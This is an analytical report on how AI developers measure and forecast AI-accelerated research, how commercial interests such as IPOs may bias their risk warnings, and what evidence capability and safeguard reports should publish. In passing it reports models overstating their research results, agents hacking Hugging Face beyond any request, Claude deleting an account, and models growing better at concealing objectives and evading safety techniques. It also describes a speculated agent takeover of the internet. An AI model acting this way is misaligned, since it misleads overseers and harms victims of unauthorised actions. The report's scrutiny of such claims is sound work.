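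But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a defence reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a good reason to hide techniques, but a weaker one to hide detailed estimates of the speed itself, which METR also could not fully publish. The measurement is also limited because the index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

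The measured factor of about 2 is far below Anthropic employees' own estimates. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Kwa recalls an earlier METR trial in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

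OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. This is still an opinion about a hypothetical trade, but the question is a better one because having to say what they would give up may have made people more careful.

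The code figures have also risen faster than the measured pace. In its filing, Anthropic put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level, up from eight times in the second quarter. Kwa's method, with the adjustment for computing power, converts a 45-fold increase in code into a research speedup of about 2.8 times, close to the top of METR's range. Either more of the new code adds little to research, or the filing counts more kinds of code.

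At OpenAI, use of agents has similarly grown much faster than the measured results. The agents' working time per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October. On OpenAI's internal version of a capability index designed by Epoch AI, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, though the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

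### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI released a measure based on pretraining loss, which does not depend on how its staff or agents spend their time. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, before they teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over all tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 4.

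In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. So OpenAI had probably improved its methods or data, not just spent more. The published evidence doesn't show how much of that improvement came from AI. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

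The factor of seven does not mean that AI is progressing seven times faster. It is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they were almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mostly because of training done after pretraining. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. During the period, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it acknowledged that it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but does not rule it out.

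Pachocki had proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped developers would agree on common limits. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Kaplan works for a competitor that would be subject to such a limit, but OpenAI's own data on GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 support his first objection. The risk of gaming is a greater problem for a future limit than for the figures already published, since most of those models predate the proposal.

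### Two tests of original research

Outside researchers have tested whether agents can do research without human guidance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026), Epoch AI reported that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a reason to be careful when developers let models rate research.

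Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their training data included the human method, so some of their improvement may come from recalling it. They still fell short with this advantage, which is evidence of a real limit, at least on this problem. To test whether newer models can invent such a method, Epoch AI would need one that people discovered after the models' training data ended.

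In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. Members of the team report in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the agents did all the engineering in these "shadow evaluations", but the original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They left more than half of their model budget unspent and ignored instructions about time and length.

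The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, and the study tested models from before July. A later model might easily learn to use its whole budget and respect a page limit, but better judgement about which idea to keep may take longer. The same design would work on any new model, as long as someone supplies new unpublished papers.

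Agents have done far better when they had a score to aim for. In April Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the starting result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

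Favaro and Clark argue that choosing problems well matters less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. METR's findings fit that argument so far, since Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from researchers using AI as an assistant. The Epoch AI and Kirgis results are therefore evidence against the idea that models could already build their successors alone, but very weak evidence against the claim that models speed up the people who build them. The division of labour between researchers and AI may also be shifting. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in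 conversation with the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited the agent with key insights.

### What a checkable forecast needs

Nobody can test a forecast on the day it appears, but the forecaster can word it so that others can test it later. It needs a date, a probability and an outcome that outsiders could observe. The forecaster should also state the assumptions and what evidence would change the estimate. The June statements have only some of this:

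| | Anthropic, 4 June | OpenAI, 8 June |
|---|---|---|
| Date | None | March 2028 |
| Probability | "Plausible" | "May" |
| Outcome | AI designs and develops its successor fully autonomously | AI does "a significant fraction" of research alongside staff |
| Main assumption | Current trends continue, with enough computing power | None stated for the date |
| What would change the forecast | A slowdown in the capability trends, by implication | Nothing stated |

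Favaro and Clark made a more testable prediction in passing, that in 2027 AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. They based it on METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete, which they said were doubling about every four months. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around it ran from 5 to 66 hours. At that rate of doubling, the range covers about 15 months of progress. METR also found that Mythos Preview was near the upper end of what its existing tasks could measure, so testing a prediction about weeks of work will require new tasks.

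Someone other than the developer also needs to judge whether a forecast came true. OpenAI planned to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the success rates it highlighted in September and November were for tasks of up to eight hours. In the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI may have met its goal, but outsiders can't tell from those figures.

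A better forecast might give a 40% chance that, by the end of 2028, a leading developer will release a model for which AI agents chose and ran at least 90% of the experiments. An independent evaluator with access to the developer's records would count the experiments. The forecast would assume that computing power keeps growing at its recent rate and that no law or agreement slows development. The forecaster could promise to lower the estimate below 20% if agents still failed most shadow evaluations at the end of 2027, and to raise it above 60% if METR found that the pace had doubled again. The same requirements apply to sceptics who expect progress to stall, and to the forecast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September.

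A stated probability also lets others score the forecast. A common method squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The 40% forecast would score 0.36 if the event happened and 0.16 if it didn't. One score proves little, since a good forecaster will often give 40% to things that happen. But if a developer published 20 such forecasts a year, readers could soon see whether events it gave a 40% chance happened about 40% of the time.

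## The warnings of September 2026 and Anthropic's share sale: how commercial interest can bias a risk account

In September 2026, an employee who had just resigned from Anthropic and the company's chief executive both issued stark warnings about AI within four days of each other. Anthropic and OpenAI were then each preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Critics suspected that the warnings were advertising, but a company with shares to sell also has reasons to understate the dangers of its products, and there were signs of both motives that autumn.

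### From a resignation to a prospectus

On 9 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had left Anthropic. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes his posts on X, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He wanted developers to coordinate and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. His announcement soon had more than 115 million views.

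Coxon's evidence was his own testimony. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was well placed to know what his colleagues believed, but that doesn't show they were right. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

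Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Coxon reached a far larger audience than they did, but his argument was not obviously new.

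On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

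Amodei linked to published evidence for both reasons, including METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The forecast goes well beyond that evidence. The attack showed that agents can coordinate and break into a company, but not how much more capable they would have to be to seize and hold most of the world's computers. Amodei gave no probability where he stated the forecast. He was also predicting an ability, so the absence of an actual takeover by September 2027 would not prove him wrong. The full headline of Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* blurred this distinction by giving 6 to 12 months as the possible time until a takeover. In January Fortune had judged Amodei largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive, but less reliable about their effects.

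Dario Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), the second step might require the US government to waive antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors.

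OpenAI had begun to slow down before Coxon resigned. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might reach "Critical", a capability threshold for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about a joint pause. When Amodei's essay appeared the next day, Altman agreed with it and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators.

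Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

On 26 October Anthropic made public its prospectus, which describes the company and its risks to potential shareholders. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%, according to an Associated Press report carried by Mint. In the prospectus of SpaceX, a rival, they fill 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15%. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the more specific admissions that models had become better at concealing their objectives and that Anthropic's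 ability to measure whether they behave as intended might therefore decline. The passages that journalists quoted describe possibilities, without probabilities or test results.

### Four critics and two replies

The best-known charges date from June, when OpenAI and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors. Daily Sabah collected four of them:

- David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors.
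- Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who had attacked Anthropic's espionage report, made similar arguments.
- Gary Marcus called both companies' talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" that addressed a public backlash against AI.
- Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argued that the real danger was already present, in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power.

If Sacks is right, we would expect Anthropic to support rules that burden its rivals more than itself. If Marcus is right, we would expect the warnings to become milder once investors have bought the shares. Whittaker's objection could hold even if every warning about the future were sincere and accurate.

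One reply is that warnings can hurt the developer that issues them. A commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that treats model announcements as advertising, wrote that companies don't normally sell products to businesses by calling the products extremely dangerous. Warnings can also invite regulation and anger a government that opposes it. But the developer may still gain more than it loses. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a sincere warning can still help sell the product, because a technology that could end civilization sounds powerful enough to justify an enormous investment.

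Another reply is that a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, though it is a reason to rely less on the speaker's word. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview would have had the same results if Anthropic cared only about its share price. Nobody can run such a test on Amodei's forecast, so his interests matter more there. His critics' interests matter too. Sacks is a venture capitalist and co-chairs a council that advises Trump, who opposes a slowdown.

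### Reasons to exaggerate

A company that warns to get attention should sound more alarming in public than in private or in its technical reports. The launch of Mythos Preview slightly fits this pattern, since Anthropic put an important caveat about its Firefox test in a footnote. Coxon, however, wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose moderate words for the press and expressed fear in private. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the companies saw his resignation as an opportunity to promote their own safety efforts, which is evidence that they used the attention but not that they invented the danger.

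If the warnings are aimed at investors, they should cluster before share sales and stress how powerful the product is. The timing fits, since both companies announced preliminary IPO filings in early June, around the time of their warnings about self-improving AI, and Amodei's essay came six weeks before the prospectus. But timing is weak evidence when companies release products so often. Daily Sabah put the interval between each company's new models at four to six weeks. At one model every five weeks, any date is within 18 days of a launch. Amodei had also called for regulation in testimony to the US Senate in 2023, long before the share sale.

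A company that wanted rules to burden its rivals would support requirements that it already met and that others would find expensive. Amodei's plan partly fits this pattern. Anthropic adopted the first step and called on governments to impose it on other leading developers. A limit on the pace of progress could also preserve the current ranking of developers, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, whether or not Amodei's concern is genuine. However, the limits would also apply to Anthropic, and its main rivals welcomed them, which they would hardly have done if they had expected to lose much. Smaller developers have more reason to worry because they would have no part in setting the limits.

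A company may also cite safety as a flattering reason for limiting access to a model when the real problem is a shortage of chips or an unfinished product. We would expect a company with this motive to cite danger when it runs short of computing power. When OpenAI ran short in September, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Siddiqui reports that it did so to preserve capacity for existing subscribers, so in this case the public heard the unflattering reason. OpenAI's August pause is harder to judge, because outsiders could not tell whether the reason was safety or a training run that had gone badly. In an article about the pause, the Chinese news outlet Yicai quoted internet users who suspected that laboratories might start blaming safety for such failures. The essay on AI hype raised a similar suspicion about the restricted release of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic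 offered a model of that class to the public two months later.

### Reasons to play down

Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be vague about past failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found, for example, that Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialized. Developers' reports on the summer's break-ins had similar gaps. In July, for instance, Anthropic did not mention an account that Claude had deleted. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether lawyers were responsible for these gaps.

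We would expect a company afraid of losing customers to present a failure as a rival's problem. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. About three weeks later, Anthropic withdrew its mild interpretation of its own models' break-ins. Amodei then wrote that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Anthropic may have learned more in between, but its first reaction suited its commercial interest.

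We would expect a company that wants to avoid regulation to oppose new rules and to delay telling officials about incidents. Both companies publicly asked for regulation in September, which counts against the first prediction, but there is some evidence for the second. In a letter to OpenAI, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited an OpenAI employee quoted in *Time* magazine, who said that incidents related to the summer's had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Blumenthal asked for a list of them. If the employee was right, OpenAI had told the public about only some of these incidents, but the quotation doesn't indicate how serious the earlier ones were.

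Finally, a developer that wants to avoid delaying a release can be expected to find reasons to regard its tests as good enough. OpenAI's August pause is evidence against this, because the company held back its largest training run while investors were complaining about its growth. Yicai reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $6.7 billion in the second quarter, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. But Altman said the pause would affect more distant releases, and that a new model was still coming soon. Astra, the model that might have reached the Critical threshold, was on sale by 11 September, at most 24 days after the announcement. OpenAI therefore accepted a real delay to later releases, but did not delay the product its customers were waiting for.

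Commercial interest can explain almost anything these companies do. A slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead, but it would also give OpenAI, which was behind, time to catch up. Because the explanation fits both companies so easily, it is little help in deciding whether either warning is true.

### How much a warning should change a reader's mind

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same outcome. A developer and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the developer gains more from the product, so they may disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

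The value of a warning depends on how often the company would have issued it anyway. Suppose a reader gives a danger a 20% chance of being real before hearing from either of two invented companies. The first warns readily and the second sparingly:

| | Ready to warn | Sparing with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of a warning if it is not | 60% | 10% |
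| Reader's belief after a warning | 27% | 64% |
| Reader's belief after silence | 6% | 8% |

For the first company, the chance that the danger is real and the company warns is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The chance that it warns when there is no real danger is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The danger is therefore real in 0.18/0.66, or 27%, of its warnings. For the second company, the figure is 0.14/0.22, or 64%. The second company fails to warn about 30% of real dangers, three times as many as the first, but its warnings deserve much more weight because it rarely raises a false alarm.

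Nobody knows these percentages for a real developer. Several warnings are also weaker evidence than they seem if they come from the same source. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei within days, but they were responding to his essay, and they run companies with similar interests.

A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe the claim it supports. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. The signal was imperfect because he still owned shares in OpenAI, but giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. People also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, so his decision isn't evidence that his forecast is right.

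Companies can send such signals too, if outsiders can see the cost. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, which is a substantial expense if the estimate is correct. The cost of the training pause depends on how well the training was going, which only OpenAI knows.

Admitting outside evaluators is a better signal, because a company with more to hide takes a bigger risk by letting them in. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with them. The signal's value will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes how consistently it has done so, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice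 to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

### What silence reveals

Under some conditions, a company cannot hide bad news by saying nothing. Suppose three developers run the same safety test, and their models fail in 1%, 5% and 20% of cases. If none of them publishes, customers can only assume the average, about 8.7%, for each. The developer with the 1% rate therefore gains by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 12.5% for the other two, so the developer with the 5% rate publishes as well, and customers can infer that the silent developer's rate is 20%. Economists call this unravelling, and it would force every company to disclose even without a law.

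The argument fails if customers don't know the company has a result. They then can't tell a developer that found a 20% failure rate from one that never ran the test. For example, the public couldn't conclude anything from OpenAI's silence about earlier incidents because it didn't know there was anything to disclose.

Customers must also be able to verify and compare what companies publish. If each developer designs its own test, the developer with the worst model can choose an easier test. Developers must also have little reason to withhold good results. If a developer might withhold a good result because the details would help attackers or competitors, or because its lawyers object, then a missing result doesn't imply bad news. Finally, someone has to notice that a result is missing and act on it. A customer choosing a chatbot for office work may not care whether the model helps hackers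 attack someone else, so the developer may lose no sales by leaving that out.

These conditions rarely hold for dangerous abilities, so a missing result is usually only weak evidence of a bad one. The evidence is stronger when a company has published results from the same test for earlier models and then stops without explanation.

### Why a prospectus lists almost everything

US law tries to replace this voluntary process for investors by requiring companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues note that companies may be liable for false statements and for misleading half-truths. Lawyers have to be able to defend each statement in a prospectus, whereas a chief executive can call a forecast "my worry" in an essay.

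The same liability encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over a harm the company left out but have little to complain about if a listed risk never occurs. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common in such filings (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Companies' warnings about cyberattacks offer a precedent. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that these warnings were at first associated with later breaches of the companies' systems. After the SEC issued guidance on disclosing such risks in 2011, companies began to disclose them regardless of their actual exposure, and the association weakened.

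Suppose an AI company would mention existential risk in its prospectus 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not. A reader who thought the danger was 20% likely to be real should then raise that estimate to only 21% after reading the warning. The page count of 93 is an even poorer measure of danger, because those pages also cover data centres, the loss of important customers and a dispute with the Pentagon.

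Specific admissions are more informative because lawyers would not routinely add them to every AI company's filing. For example, Anthropic said that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques. Outside evaluators could check that claim, and a company that only wanted to look cautious could have written something vaguer.

A prospectus also describes risks from the investor's point of view. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business". People injured in such an incident would describe the harm differently, and a prospectus doesn't have to mention harms to others that would never cost the company money.

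### Whether companies disclose the harms that occur

To test how much this matters, Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 recorded AI incidents to the SEC filings of the companies that had provided or used the systems. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it later disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident in a special one. A language model classified most of the material, and its labels agreed closely with a person's on samples of 100.

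In half of the cases (950), the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the incident. Disclosure depended heavily on who bore the harm. Companies disclosed the type of risk involved for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. This gap is consistent with the idea that companies disclose a risk in their filings once somebody can make them pay for the harm. Companies reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents.

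The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but part of this drop may come from companies listing more risks. When the researchers randomly reassigned the types of risk among each company's incidents in a given year, 54% of system failures still matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 62% in the real data. Much of the companies' apparent foresight about system failures may therefore come from disclosing so many kinds of risk.

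The study does not show that companies broke the law, because an incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet. It matched only general types of risk, so a vague sentence could count as a disclosure, and the true coverage is probably lower.

### Distant dangers and present harms

A company can also bias its account by choosing which dangers to discuss, even if everything it says is accurate. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was pushing aside present dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons that already kill people. Whittaker made a similar point about jobs and surveillance. If they are right, we would expect developers to say much more about harms that have no victims yet than about harms that do.

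The public statements of September fit this fairly well. Amodei mentioned economic disruption, but he based his case for slowing down on self-improvement and a future swarm. The companies' formal documents cover a wider range of risks. Anthropic's prospectus includes surveillance by authoritarian governments, the concentration of wealth and power, and extinction.

Large listed companies show almost the reverse pattern. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each acknowledged. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, a present harm, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Almost none of the 200 companies acknowledged the concentration of power, which Whittaker had named. A bank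 paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers report that it did not influence the data or the analysis.

The companies in this sample were therefore much less likely than Anthropic and OpenAI to mention misalignment, at least in documents from early 2026. The two laboratories may exaggerate the danger, the larger companies may play it down, or the dangers may differ with the models each company builds. Neither study can show which explanation is right, because both exclude companies that were not yet publicly traded. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the SEC study except Alphabet. If Anthropic completes its share sale, it will have to file regular reports, and researchers can then compare its long list of risks with later incidents.

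## What developers should publish and what the law requires

Securities law requires companies to tell shareholders about dangers to the business, but not to show how they tested a model. In several of the earlier cases, much of the dispute was about a few missing numbers that would not have helped an attacker if published, such as how many of the espionage group's break-ins had succeeded.

### A list of evidence

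To support a claim about what a model can do, a developer should publish:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on during the test
- some of the test's tasks, and whether they are typical of the rest
- the elicitation, including tools, prompts, token limit and staff time, and whether the score was still rising at the limit
- the baseline and how the developer obtained it
- the result of every attempt, including failures and discarded runs, with a range of uncertainty
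- other tests of the same ability, especially those the model failed

Developers can easily leave out the last item, and outsiders will struggle to notice that it is missing. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests of an ability the model doesn't have, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that it does. The chance that at least one test looks positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the developer publishes only that test, readers will see a sound method and a significant result, and will wrongly conclude that the model has the ability.

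To support a forecast of harm, it should publish:

- the threat model: who attacks, with what resources, against whom
- how much the model helps that attacker, compared with the tools they already have
- the main assumptions, such as how quickly the victims would recover
- a probability and a date
- results that would lower the estimate

A developer may be unable to settle on one probability. Publishing a range, such as 1 to 10%, is still useful because readers learn that the developer considers the harm unlikely but not negligible.

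To support a claim about safeguards, it should publish:

- which safeguards it tested, and on which version of the model
- who attacked them, who paid the attackers, how long they spent and what they knew about the safeguards
- how often the safeguards failed, and how useful the model's answers were when they did
- the remaining risk, including any users or traffic that the safeguards don't cover

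If nobody gets past a filter in ten hours of trying, that is much weaker evidence that it works than if nobody does in 3,000. Which traffic the filter covers matters just as much. While Anthropic's biological filters were off for its contractors' traffic, even a perfect test score would have given no information about those conversations.

### The list filled in for an invented model

Suppose the developer of the invented water plant model runs a larger test than the ten attempts described earlier. Its summary might look like this:

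| Item | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Version | The model on sale since 3 March, with its refusals and filters switched off |
| Task | Take over a simulated water plant in six stages; one typical stage is public |
| Elicitation | 50 million tokens per attempt, standard hacking tools, three engineers for four weeks; score still rising at the limit |
| Attempts | 12 takeovers in 40 attempts (30%, with a 95% range of 18 to 45%); 3 more runs discarded because the simulator crashed |
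| Baseline | Previous model: 2 in 40 |
| Failed test | 0 takeovers in 20 attempts when staff were defending the plant |
| Threat model | Two or three criminals with no experience of industrial systems and $20,000, attacking a small plant |
| Help to beginners | 6 of 30 students succeeded with the model, 3 of 30 with a search engine and ordinary tools |
| Forecast | 4% chance that such a group uses the model to cut off 10,000 people's water for a day by the end of 2028 |
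| Main assumption | Small plants take at least a day to restore the supply |
| What would lower it | Below 1% if staff restore the water within an hour in nine of ten exercises |
| Safeguard test | 12 outside testers, paid by the developer, spent 300 hours and made 2,000 harmful requests |
| Safeguard failures | 60 requests (3%) got useful help |
| Remaining risk | Attackers who keep trying, or who steal the model |

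The developer could still truthfully announce that its model had taken over a water plant 12 times. But readers of the summary would also know that the model never did so against a defended plant. They could work out that the 10-percentage-point difference between the two groups of students has a 95% range of about −8 to +28, so the trial doesn't establish whether the model helps beginners at all.

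Readers can also use the summary to question the developer's safeguards. If each harmful request has an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 of them has a 78% chance of getting useful help at least once. If the developer bans accounts after ten such requests, the chance falls to 26%, unless the attacker opens a new account. Readers therefore need to know how many tries the developer allows, as well as the 3% figure.

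### STREAM, a standard for reporting biology and chemistry tests

The most detailed published standard of this kind covers tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting such tests in a system card, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups:

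| Group | Examples of what a report must state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions; how graders worked and how far they agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; active safeguards; techniques used |
| Model performance | Average or best scores; uncertainty; number of runs |
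| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion; what would disprove it; predictions; disagreements |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so a test that experts grade and that has a human baseline has to meet 23 of them. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The information must be in the system card itself, so a developer gets no credit for a baseline that readers would have to look up in someone else's paper.

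The standard is demanding. For full credit on its criterion about scores, for example, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, justify them, and disclose whether it chose them before running the test. In the standard's model answer, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score is only weak evidence for that skill and leads to more tests. If Anthropic had explained the threshold in its Opus 4 uplift trial this way, someone might have noticed that no score could reach it.

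The interpretation criteria would also address Zach Stein-Perlman's complaint that companies publish scores without saying which results would have changed their minds. Developers must say how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what they meant. Readers would learn more from a sentence such as "two of our five biologists thought the model had crossed the threshold" than from another benchmark score.

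STREAM covers only reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. The first version is designed for question sets and similar benchmarks and gives only preliminary advice on uplift trials. Most of the criteria would suit hacking tests with little change, and the standard's designers expect that extension to be fairly easy.

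### Evaluation Cards and what reports leave out

The 2026 proposal *Evaluation Cards* takes a different approach to the same problem. Its designers expected few developers to fill in another form, so they built a tool that collects published results and descriptions of benchmarks from existing databases and combines them into one record. Each record has four signals for readers:

- whether the report gives the settings needed to repeat the test
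- how complete the documentation is
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the result
- whether different reports of the same test are comparable

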